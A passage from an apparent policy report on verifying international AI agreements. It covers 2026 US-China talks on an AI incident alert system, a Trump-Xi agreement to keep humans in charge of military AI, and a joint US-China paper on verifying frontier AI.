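Most of this work concerns what is technically possible. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, state that they did not assess friction over sovereignty. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, observe that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether states can verify it. For the hosts in this record, verification can also depend on politics, because governments have refused equipment without technical proof against it.

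The United States and China have begun to discuss AI safety, but on matters that need no verification chip. On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that it would cover incidents that threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not said whether it would accept the proposal. In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how this will work.

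The closest thing to a Chinese expert response is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper published on 24 November 2026 by a group that includes Chinese researchers such as Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong. It distinguishes verification based on oversight, on proofs and on infrastructure, and discusses how the two countries could develop the technology through research that both trust. It also says that practical arrangements will need more testing and discussions with public authorities and industry. The paper covers verification in general and does not commit the Chinese government to anything. No Chinese official is known to have commented publicly on flexHEG, the trusted data centre or the six layers.
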